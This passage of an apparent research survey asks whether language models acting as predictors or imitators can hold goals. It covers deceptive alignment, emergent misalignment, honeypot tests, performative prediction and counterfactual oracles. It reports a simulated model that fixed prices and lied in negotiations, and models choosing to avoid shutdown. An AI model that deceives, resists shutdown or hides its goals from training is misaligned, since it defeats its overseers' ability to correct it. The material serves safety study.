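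Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious objection. Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to interpret the behaviour as pursuing one goal by different means. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent playing chess on Tuesday wants to win, but has no interest in the poem written in Monday's conversation. This is close to the simulator view, except that it treats the characters as real agents for as long as they last. The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the variation, and that what looks like inconsistency is often lying. That reply needs some independent support, because almost any set of answers is consistent with a goal as vague as pleasing people.

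They also note that a coding agent gets its goals from the user's instructions, and that each session starts fresh. These are good reasons to doubt that the agent has a mind much like ours, but they are less reassuring about safety, because an agent can cause harm in a single session while pursuing a goal someone else gave it.

### Hubinger's behavioural tests

A model with bad goals of its own can write the same sentence as a model that is predicting what a badly behaved AI would do. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has suggested several ways to tell the two apart by how they respond to changes in their situation.

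The easiest test to run uses a prompt full of examples in which the assistant behaves badly. To a predictor, these examples are evidence about which character it is writing. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the assistant is decent rather than malicious. Suppose also that decent assistants give a harmful answer 1% of the time and malicious ones 80% of the time. Before the predictor sees any examples, it gives a harmful answer a probability of about 2%. Each harmful example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 80, so the probability that the next answer will be harmful rises to 36% after one example and 79% after two. A better predictor will more readily continue the bad behavior.

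An agent with good aims has no such reason to continue. If it finds that it has given four people dangerous advice, it still wants the fifth person to be safe, and it might well stop to correct the earlier answers.

The results are harder to interpret than this suggests, because post-training can make a predictor very confident about which character it is writing. If the starting odds against a malicious assistant were a billion to one, the predictor in the example would continue as a harmless assistant after four harmful answers and switch to a malicious one after the fifth. So a model that keeps giving harmless answers after a short prompt could be an agent with good aims or a predictor that strongly expects the assistant to be harmless, and longer prompts are more informative. A model that starts giving harmful answers isn't necessarily a pure predictor either, since an agent that aims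 to please might take the examples as a request for more of the same.

Chat models seem to respond partly as predictors would. When someone writes the start of the assistant's reply so that it agrees to a harmful request, the model often continues and complies. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a network that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, both examples of a trait in the prompt and training on that trait can strengthen the corresponding pattern.

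Another of Hubinger's tests gives the model information about how other AIs behave. For example, the model could be shown convincing proof that most deceptive AIs trained in a certain way end up valuing a particular thing. A deceptive AI already has its own goal and has little reason to change it, but a model that is predicting a deceptive AI should start writing a character that values that thing. The equivalent test with well-behaved models is less decisive, because a helpful agent could also learn something from what other helpful AIs do. Both tests work only if the model believes what it reads.

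The last test relies on a predictor giving different answers about as often as it considers them likely. Researchers sometimes offer a model a fake opportunity to misbehave, known as a honeypot. Suppose 99% of deceptive AIs would recognize a certain honeypot as fake. A single deceptive agent is then 99% likely to be one of those, and repeating the test on it may reveal nothing. A predictor of deceptive AIs should also reproduce the behavior of the 1% that would be fooled, so it should misbehave in about one of every hundred attempts. Three hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

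### Training that changes the character

If post-training mostly adjusts a character, a small amount of it might change the character's whole personality, and this does happen. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an assistant's answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave malicious answers to a wide range of questions. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

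In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, then tested it on 44 questions from the earlier study. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

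Marks and colleagues link recommending a faulty brake repair to recommending bank robbery because the same sort of person might do both, even though the first doesn't logically imply the second. Their persona selection model holds that pretraining teaches a network to write many different characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. Someone who slips security flaws into a beginner's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on the flawed code makes the network write an assistant with those traits everywhere.

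Inoculation prompting is a good test of this explanation. Researchers train a model on the same flawed code but change the user's message to ask for it. The assistant in the examples is now following instructions, which is no sign of malice, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. If the flawed code itself caused the misalignment, changing the request should have made little difference.

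Wang and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They had built it from GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they called a toxic persona, is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

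Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

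Narrow fine-tuning makes some of a model's answers more misaligned than others, and these differences seem to come partly from what the model was like beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity when it reads a test question, measured before fine-tuning, helps to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already present in the model.

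These models acquired a villain's manner, but it is less clear that they also acquired a villain's goals. Most of the 44 questions ask for advice or opinions, and a model can recommend robbing a bank in one reply without pursuing any goal. To show that the new character has goals, researchers would need to give it a long task and see whether it tries different ways of reaching the same bad outcome.

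### What models learn from text about AI

The assistant is an AI, so a network that draws its characters from pretraining text may base the assistant on what people have written about AI. Much of that writing is fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and some is research on how they might. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

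They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered scenarios like those in one group of questions, drawn mainly from articles. Another group, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
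|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to questions they did not cover. The evidence that negative writing about AI makes models worse is weaker. Models chose the misaligned option 45% and 51% of the time, both close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and the extra stories about bad AI made no difference on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm, although the filter also removed more than 9% of the pretraining data, including some material on other non-human villains.

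Some of this survived post-training. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to target. That may be right, but the result fits poorly with the simple idea that models become whatever their training text describes. These are also small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers may differ from what a large model does with tools.

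### Why a character's goal can still do harm

A goal can have effects even if it belongs to a character rather than to the network. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the job of maximizing a business's profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. If the business had been real, its customers would have paid the higher prices even if the network was only writing what a ruthless manager would do.

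Software can carry out what the network writes whether or not the network cares about the outcome, as with the script that deletes files. Each result is then added to the prompt, and the network predicts what the character does next. The system can pursue an instrumental goal, such as staying switched on, as long as the character would see that it is useful, and a capable network can predict that a determined character would see this.

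Characters have weaknesses that an agent with a fixed goal would lack. They can disappear when the subject changes, and training gives a base model no incentive to keep them going. They may also fail because characters like them usually fail in stories. A scaffold can make a character much less likely to disappear by repeating its goal and history in every prompt, and post-training reduces the risk further by making the same assistant appear in almost every conversation.

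Even a developer who understood the characters thoroughly might miss some dangers. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write the characters Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked. The system still deceives its users, but a developer who checked each character for signs of lying would not detect it.

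Whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it writes matters more for fixing misbehavior than for the immediate damage. If a network misbehaves because it predicts that an AI would misbehave, better examples in its training text or a different description of the situation in the prompt can change that prediction. A network with a hidden goal of its own might learn from the same examples only how a well-behaved AI is supposed to sound, without losing that goal.

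## Whether a predictor could acquire a hidden goal

A network could write only harmless characters throughout its training and still form a hidden goal, one that belongs to none of those characters and differs from the objective the network was trained on. The prediction loss doesn't reward changing the world, so a hidden goal could arise in pretraining only as a by-product of learning to predict. Researchers have suggested several ways this might happen. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six of them and reject them all.

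### The argument from imitation

Cohen and Hutter write about imitation learners, which are systems trained to do what a human demonstrator would do. A text predictor is one kind, because choosing words according to its predictions imitates people writing. They claim that a sufficiently advanced imitation learner is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

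The prediction loss penalises a model for giving probability to words that no person would write, but the penalty can be tiny or absent. If a model reserves 5% of its probability for such words, it adds about 0.05 to its average loss, and training will reduce that. If it reserves one part in a million, it adds about 0.000001, which would have almost no effect on training. Strange behaviour that never appears during training adds nothing. So anyone who argues that a predictor could attempt a takeover has to explain why a network that predicts well in training would behave differently later.

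Cohen and Hutter think their basic argument puts the burden of proof on anyone telling such a story. In most of the six stories, part of the network takes control of the network's output for its own purposes. Paul Christiano considers his own story only possibly correct for the systems people will build, and Gwern Branwen considers his just plausible enough to discuss.

### A subroutine that chooses what to think about

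The oldest of the six comes from Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which discusses "oracles", superintelligent systems that would only answer questions. He argued that an oracle would need goals "in order to decide how to think", contrary to a common suggestion, because it would have to choose what information to acquire and which methods to use. He was imagining a system that also improves its own code, which a network in pretraining does not do.

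Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation. Predicting a person well sometimes requires choosing which thoughts to think, they argue, and these choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources. They conclude that the part of the network that makes the choices will recognise this and try to take control.

In the interview example, a model has to predict a physics professor's answer. The network has limited computation, which it could use on the professor's way of speaking or on the physics. Suppose training produces a subroutine that makes this choice, and that the subroutine is an agent whose goal is an accurate prediction. To choose well, it needs some model of what its choices lead to. Cohen and Hutter describe two models it might have.

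In the simple model, a choice has no effects after the computation ends. If the subroutine concentrates on the physics, for example, that leads to further calculations and then to a prediction with some expected accuracy. The subroutine may know a lot about professors and the rest of the Earth, because it has to help predict people, but in this model its choices don't change anything outside the computation.

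In the complex model, the subroutine runs on a particular computer on Earth, and each of its choices changes that computer's state and, through it, the outside world. Only this model would give the subroutine a reason to consider taking control of people.

Past experience can't show which model is right, because both give the same expected accuracy for every choice the subroutine has made so far. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect outside the machine until it produces an output. Yudkowsky points out that electrons and spinning hard drives physically affect their surroundings, and Cohen and Hutter grant that unintended routes to the outside world may exist. But before the subroutine first exploited such a route, it would have no evidence that its choices could affect anything outside the machine.

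Cohen and Hutter therefore appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. In a standard formal version, an explanation that takes L bits to describe starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose the complex model takes 20 more bits to describe than the simple one. The simple one then starts out about a million times more probable. Each observation multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave it. Here the two models always give the same probability, so the odds are still about a million to one at the end of training.

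Cohen and Hutter argue that the complex model requires more than the subroutine's existing detailed picture of the Earth, even though that picture includes the computer the subroutine runs on. They reason that an agent comparing its options also needs to know what would happen if it did something it won't actually do. For example, a complete film of a city shows a driver turning right at a junction, but not what would have happened if she had turned left.

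They also argue that the physics of a simulated world doesn't determine where an agent's actions enter it. A flight simulator with perfect aerodynamics still needs a programmer to connect the joystick to one of the aircraft. Similarly, the complex model has to connect the subroutine's choices to particular memory cells in a particular machine on Earth. The simple model also needs a connection, but it can treat the choice as one variable in a very small environment.

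This argument seems right about ordinary pretraining, and part of it holds even if we can't measure simplicity. Keeping track of what happens after a prediction doesn't make the prediction more accurate, so training doesn't reinforce it. The subroutine's goal is also short-lived, so power would be even less useful to the subroutine than to the coffee-fetcher.

The remaining doubt is about generalisation. Pretraining text includes many descriptions of language models and the data centres they run in. A network that can reason about other machines might apply the same reasoning to itself, even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think this wouldn't happen by default, but they don't show that it is impossible.

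### Deceptive alignment

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called deceptive alignment. Suppose a network contains a subagent with a goal that extends well beyond the current prediction, and the subagent understands it is in training. It realises that poor predictions will lead the training software to change the network's parameters, which might change its goal. So it makes the network imitate humans well until training ends, then uses the network's outputs to take control after deployment. Throughout training, this network has the same loss as an honest predictor, so developers can't tell the two apart by measuring the loss.

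Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen and took its examples from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment that persists from step to step. Hubinger has said that the argument applies to all kinds of machine learning. In an imitation learner, however, the subagent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs influence later changes to its parameters, and that its outputs after deployment will affect the world. As with the subroutine above, nothing the subagent observes requires it to believe in a world that continues past the next update. It would also need some reason to regard the network after thousands of updates as itself. Existing planning programs work without any such idea of themselves.

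Cohen and Hutter also object that the subagent could not protect itself. Some part of the network must work out what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only important job is to approve the result. They remark that a rock could do that, and they expect training to replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters to improve the predictions.

Suppose that "Monday" comes next 70% of the time and the network gives it exactly that probability. By the formula given earlier, the gradient for the score of "Monday" is −0.3 when the recorded word is "Monday" and 0.7 when it is another word. These average to zero, since 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, but neither is zero. So even a perfect prediction is followed by a small change to the parameters, and the subagent can't prevent that change by predicting better.

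The calculation also shows a limit of the objection, because changes that average zero don't push steadily against the subagent. If the subagent always approves, and small changes to its parameters would not alter that, the loss hardly depends on those parameters and training may leave them mostly unchanged. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design. They expect the subagent's abilities to fade through disuse when it shares its parameters with the part that imitates humans, much as a network trained on pictures and sound would get worse at sound if training continued with pictures alone.

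It is also hard to see how the subagent would develop. Training changes a network gradually, so a competent deceiver would presumably start as an incompetent one. An incompetent deceiver would sometimes mistake training for deployment and spoil a prediction, and the next update would weaken whatever had caused the mistake. The deceiver would have to improve faster than training removed it, even though it would make the network's predictions no more accurate than an honest predictor's.

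A deceptive predictor could have the same loss as an honest one, but that is also weak evidence that training would produce it. A network that predicted perfectly in training and wrote only soup recipes after deployment would have the same loss, and nobody expects training to produce that. We would need some reason to think that training favours networks with hidden goals over the many others that fit equally well. One suggested reason is that many different goals would lead a sufficiently shrewd agent to behave well in training, so there are many ways for training to produce such an agent.

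Whether that reason is any good depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some networks more readily than others that score equally well. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* quotes a statement of the case for deceptive alignment that includes the concession "we don't understand machine learning (ML) inductive biases very well". Cohen and Hutter appeal to simplicity, while Bengio and colleagues claim more optimistically that dangerous predictors are rare, but both arguments assume a bias that nobody has measured for this kind of subagent. How simple an explanation is also depends on the language used to describe it, and a neural network's parameters are a very unusual language.

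### A civilisation inside the predictor

Christiano's argument, which Cohen and Hutter call the Cartesian demon, concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can fully carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some very short programs generate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains that some of those universes may contain beings who want to influence anyone predicting in this way. The beings could broadcast data that matched ours until some crucial moment, then switch to something false that served their interests. A predictor that gave their program enough weight would repeat the falsehood.

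Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation always does better. The beings can't know which world the predictor is in, so they have to pick a target at random from the worlds worth influencing. A shorter program could pick from the same worlds directly, without first simulating a civilisation, and it would explain the past data equally well with no sabotage. They add that if we found the demon explanation more convincing, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

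Christiano and Cohen argued about this in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano thinks that an advanced civilisation could make the attempt with very few resources. If it chose at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying, this would reduce the weight of the relevant explanation by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. It could also send its message in many ways at once, which he considers more likely to get through than the readings of an ordinary camera. Cohen answers that the civilisation has no way to learn which features of its universe the program outputs, so its intelligence gives it no advantage over guessing. He also thinks Christiano's story repeatedly has the civilisation choose at random instead of pursuing its goal sensibly.

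Later critics disagree about how much of the argument holds. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that beings inside a computable universe can't run the uncomputable method they are supposed to influence. They could study practical methods, but those would favour fast programs over ones that simulate entire galaxies. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so its hypotheses must explain why its data come from a decision maker's viewpoint rather than, for example, from inside a star. A hypothesis containing beings who care only about influencing decision makers would explain this with little added complexity. Even so, Wyeth guesses that the danger isn't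 real in practice and is unsure whether it matters for AI alignment.

It matters very little for present language models, because a transformer performs far too little computation per token to simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves. The general worry that a predictor might contain something that reasons about the predictor still applies, but for a language model this is the same as the worry about deceptive alignment.

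### Plans that come from imitating people

The other three arguments start from the fact that people plan, so a good imitation of them will include planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible network trained to copy human decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly the same process. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit and so could have instrumental goals that the person lacks. Krueger adds that such mistakes may be fairly harmless, and is quite uncertain about the whole issue.

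Cohen and Hutter answer a slightly different version of this concern, in which the network models human actions as "do X as well as possible" because that is a simpler description than "do X as a person would". They reply that no human action looks like the work of an agent that would take over the world just to make sure of X. Even people who agonise over a paper for hours are easy to distinguish from such an agent. A network that learned optimal planning for a few situations and human planning for the rest would also be a needlessly complicated model of the data.

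This reply answers Krueger's example in most cases. Someone who plans a week ahead buys a week's food and spends the rest of the money, while an unlimited planner would start saving on the first day, so we could tell them apart from even a short record of their behavior. The reply is weaker when the data fit both possibilities, as with the program that learned to collect useless keys. A network could make a similar mistake about a human goal, which would probably be much smaller than planning to conquer the world but could still be harmful.

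In Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a network comes to treat its own recent actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and then continues that story. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone arranges it, as with ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator gave it destructive goals. Even then, the network would be imitating a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. An author can write that the machine outwitted every government, but typing that sentence into a command line would achieve nothing. This is a good argument against a complete takeover, but a weaker one against smaller harms that human authors know how to describe, such as breaking into a poorly defended computer.

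The last argument comes from a 2023 post by Yudkowsky, who wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do means-end reasoning. This is hard to dispute as a claim about ability. Cohen and Hutter object to the further claim that the planning part would try to gain control. A planning subroutine takes in a goal, a set of available actions and their effects, and returns a plan. If it is helping to predict a businesswoman who sells computers, it might work out which emails she would send to her suppliers, but it does not send them. Something else has to connect the network's output to an email account, which developers now do routinely.

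### How much protection imitation gives

In their basic argument, Cohen and Hutter infer what people would do from what they have done. But nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so we can't learn from history whether people would decline to use it. Plenty of rulers have taken as much power as they could get. An imitator with unprecedented power would have to extrapolate from people who had much less, and taking control might be what a human would do. The claim that few people would accept human extinction is better supported, because a ruler's family and admirers would die along with everyone else.

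Even so, a good imitator reproduces rare kinds of people as well as common ones. If one person in 10,000 would accept human extinction, a million runs that each imitate a randomly chosen person would include about a hundred imitations of such people. These runs are not very alarming if they are no more capable than the people they imitate. Much of the safety of imitation may therefore come from limited ability, and less of it from human motives than Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests.

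That limit may not last. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, agrees that imitation has many of the same safety benefits as prediction, but sees no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from. A predictor might surpass them by predicting people it has never seen, such as researchers in a hypothetical situation, though it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. Developers have obvious reasons to want this extra ability, and the more of it they get, the more they will have to rely on the predicted person's motives.

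Imitation can also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that one mistake can lead to events completely different from those the demonstrator would have caused. If an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of doing something the demonstrator wouldn't, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake and a 0.7% chance of getting through 500. After a mistake, it may face circumstances that its training data never covered, where good performance in training is weak evidence of what it will do.

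As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. The remaining probability is its chance of asking the demonstrator for help. For example, suppose one plausible model of a driver gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, while another gives 60% and 40%. Taking the lower figure for each action gives 60% and 10%, so the imitator asks for help 30% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Requests for help also quickly become rarer. An ordinary language model doesn't ask for help in this way, so the proof does not apply to it.

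Extinction is also a narrow measure of harm. Humans commit fraud and start wars, and a faithful imitation of them would sometimes do the same. Thousands of copies of an imitator can run at once, so imitators could do great damage without being able to kill everyone. They might also help one group dominate the rest, which many people would consider a catastrophe even if nobody died.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can treat imitation learners more lightly than agents trained to achieve long-term goals as competently as possible. This is reasonable for the risk they discuss, but it applies more to base models than to finished products, because *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current leading language models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a predictive base model.

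### Looking for a goal inside a base model

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, might eventually make some of these arguments unnecessary. So far it has been better at finding what information a network contains, and whether the network uses it, than at finding goals. The Othello and encyclopedia experiments did the former for networks trained only to predict, but neither tested whether the network itself had goals.

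Finding a goal represented inside a base model wouldn't show that the model has that goal, because the goal could belong to a character the model is predicting, such as a blackmailer. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal either, because such a feature would help any model predict text by morally dubious characters. Better evidence would be an internal state that was active across unrelated documents and pushed the predictions towards the same real-world outcome, even when this made them less accurate.

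Failing to find such a state would not be conclusive either. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activity as it processes a sample of ordinary text, so the autoencoder could easily miss a subagent that did nothing detectable on that text. Behavioural tests have a similar problem. The base model's roughly even odds in the coin-toss experiment suggest that it had no preference between the two tasks. But if a hidden goal affected the model's behaviour on only one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including such a prompt.

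Researchers could test their tools by training a hidden goal into a base model and checking whether the tools find it. If the tools reliably found planted goals, finding nothing in an ordinary base model would be much stronger evidence that it has none. This evidence would still not be conclusive, because a goal that arose on its own might look quite different inside the network from a planted one.

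## Predictions that change what they predict

A model's predictions in pretraining cannot alter the text being predicted, because it already exists, but a published forecast can affect the outcome. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably collapse, readers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. A forecaster scored only on accuracy can then do well either by judging the bank correctly or by frightening its depositors. Such a score can therefore favour some outcomes over others, even if the forecaster starts with no preference about what happens to the bank.

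### Forecasts that come true once published

A self-affecting prediction is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their main example, a lender judges that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when police respond to a forecast of crime and deter it.

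Some forecasts are still correct after people have reacted to them. Suppose a bank's depositors ignore any published probability of a run below 80%, and a run then happens half the time. At 80% or above they panic, and a run happens 99% of the time. A forecast of 60% is wrong because the chance stays at 50%, and a forecast of 90% is wrong because the panic raises the chance to 99%. Only forecasts of 50% and 99% match the chance of a run after depositors react. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such forecasts fixed points and treats them as the standard of honesty, since readers can rely on the number they are given.

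Both forecasts are honest, but they don't score equally well. At 50%, the expected prediction loss is 0.693. At 99%, it is

−0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.056

Anyone who picks the forecaster with the most accurate record will therefore pick the one that announces a near-certain run, and will get almost twice as many runs. A forecaster scores better when its forecast makes the outcome more certain, whatever that outcome is. If a reassuring forecast could calm depositors until the chance of a run fell to 1%, forecasting 1% would have the same expected loss, 0.056, as forecasting a near-certain run, so accuracy would be no reason to prefer the reassuring forecast.

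LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the incentive with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The footballer has to play badly to make his prediction come true, whereas the newspaper only has to print its forecast. Checking the forecasts afterwards may not expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning no practical test could tell them apart.

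Alignment researchers sometimes call an imagined machine of this kind a Predict-O-Matic, after Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) continued the discussion in a series on predictions and self-awareness. The bank run supports the claim in the title of the next post in the series, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Forecasting software could end up at 99% simply because someone kept the best-scoring version, even if the software did not represent itself or its readers.

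### When the loss rewards influence

Predicting a near-certain run loses its advantage if the outcomes are already on record. Suppose half of the banks in an archive suffered runs. A model that gives every bank a 50% chance of a run has an average loss of 0.693, while one that gives every bank a 99% chance has an average loss of 2.31.

The difference shows up in the slope of the loss. Let p be the forecast and f(p) the probability of a run once people have read it. The expected loss is −f(p) log p − [1 − f(p)] log(1 − p), and differentiating it gives

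slope = [p − f(p)] / [p(1 − p)] − f′(p) log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term measures inaccuracy and is zero when the forecast matches the true probability. The term after the minus sign measures influence, since f′(p) is how much the probability of a run rises as the forecast rises. On a fixed record f′(p) is zero, so only accuracy matters. At a fixed point the inaccuracy term is zero but the influence term usually isn't, so a forecaster can lower its loss by moving away from the honest answer. If publication makes the event more likely, the loss falls as the forecast moves towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

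The depositors in the example above don't create this problem because they respond only to a threshold, so small changes in the forecast near 50% or 99% don't affect them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors respond gradually, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, the forecast with the lowest expected prediction loss is about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time. The exaggeration frightens a few more depositors, which makes a run more certain, and this lowers the expected loss by more than the small error raises it.

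Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the public's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the true probabilities after people respond to it. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and a quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but only by making accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this in general.

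Whether a system takes advantage of its influence depends on the training procedure. Developers could publish a forecast, record what happens, fit a new model to the record and repeat. Each fit treats the recorded outcomes as given, so it reduces the forecast's error but ignores the forecast's influence on those outcomes. In a simplified version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the published forecast. If the first forecast is 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The next forecast is 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%, and later forecasts settle at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. Retraining doesn't lead to a forecast of 83%, which would have a lower average squared error even though the true chance would then be only 77%.

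So retraining can lead to honest forecasts without favoring one over another. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may never converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of these methods, describes variants that penalize large jumps between rounds.

Retraining can settle on a bad result. If developers began with a forecast of 85% for the bank with the 80% threshold, retraining would move the forecast to 99% and keep it there, though nothing in the procedure favours bank runs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest loss, when the loss takes into account the model's effect on the data.

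### Oracles whose scored answers nobody reads

The idea entered AI safety through work on oracles. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, a superintelligent system that maximises its reward and would manipulate its users to do so. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if it expected nobody to read the answer.

After the oracle writes an answer, the software usually shuts it down with no reward and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer is erased before anyone sees it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Since only answers that nobody reads can earn a reward, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes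 through a diagram. What happens in the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to influence it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would come true exactly, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network learned only from erasure events, so training did not reward it for finding such forecasts. Its error fell to zero on erasure events but not on published forecasts.

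The published answers can therefore be wrong about the actual world, which is sometimes what the user wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A regulator who learns that a bank would probably fail without intervention can act to prevent the failure. An answer about a world without the forecast is less useful for a question like tomorrow's traffic, because most drivers will read the forecast.

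The design also depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer describes a world in which people read the second one's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must test the treatment in the erased cases, or there is no outcome to score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest, which doesn't require hiding answers. None of them then gains an advantage from an outcome that is easier for all of them to predict.

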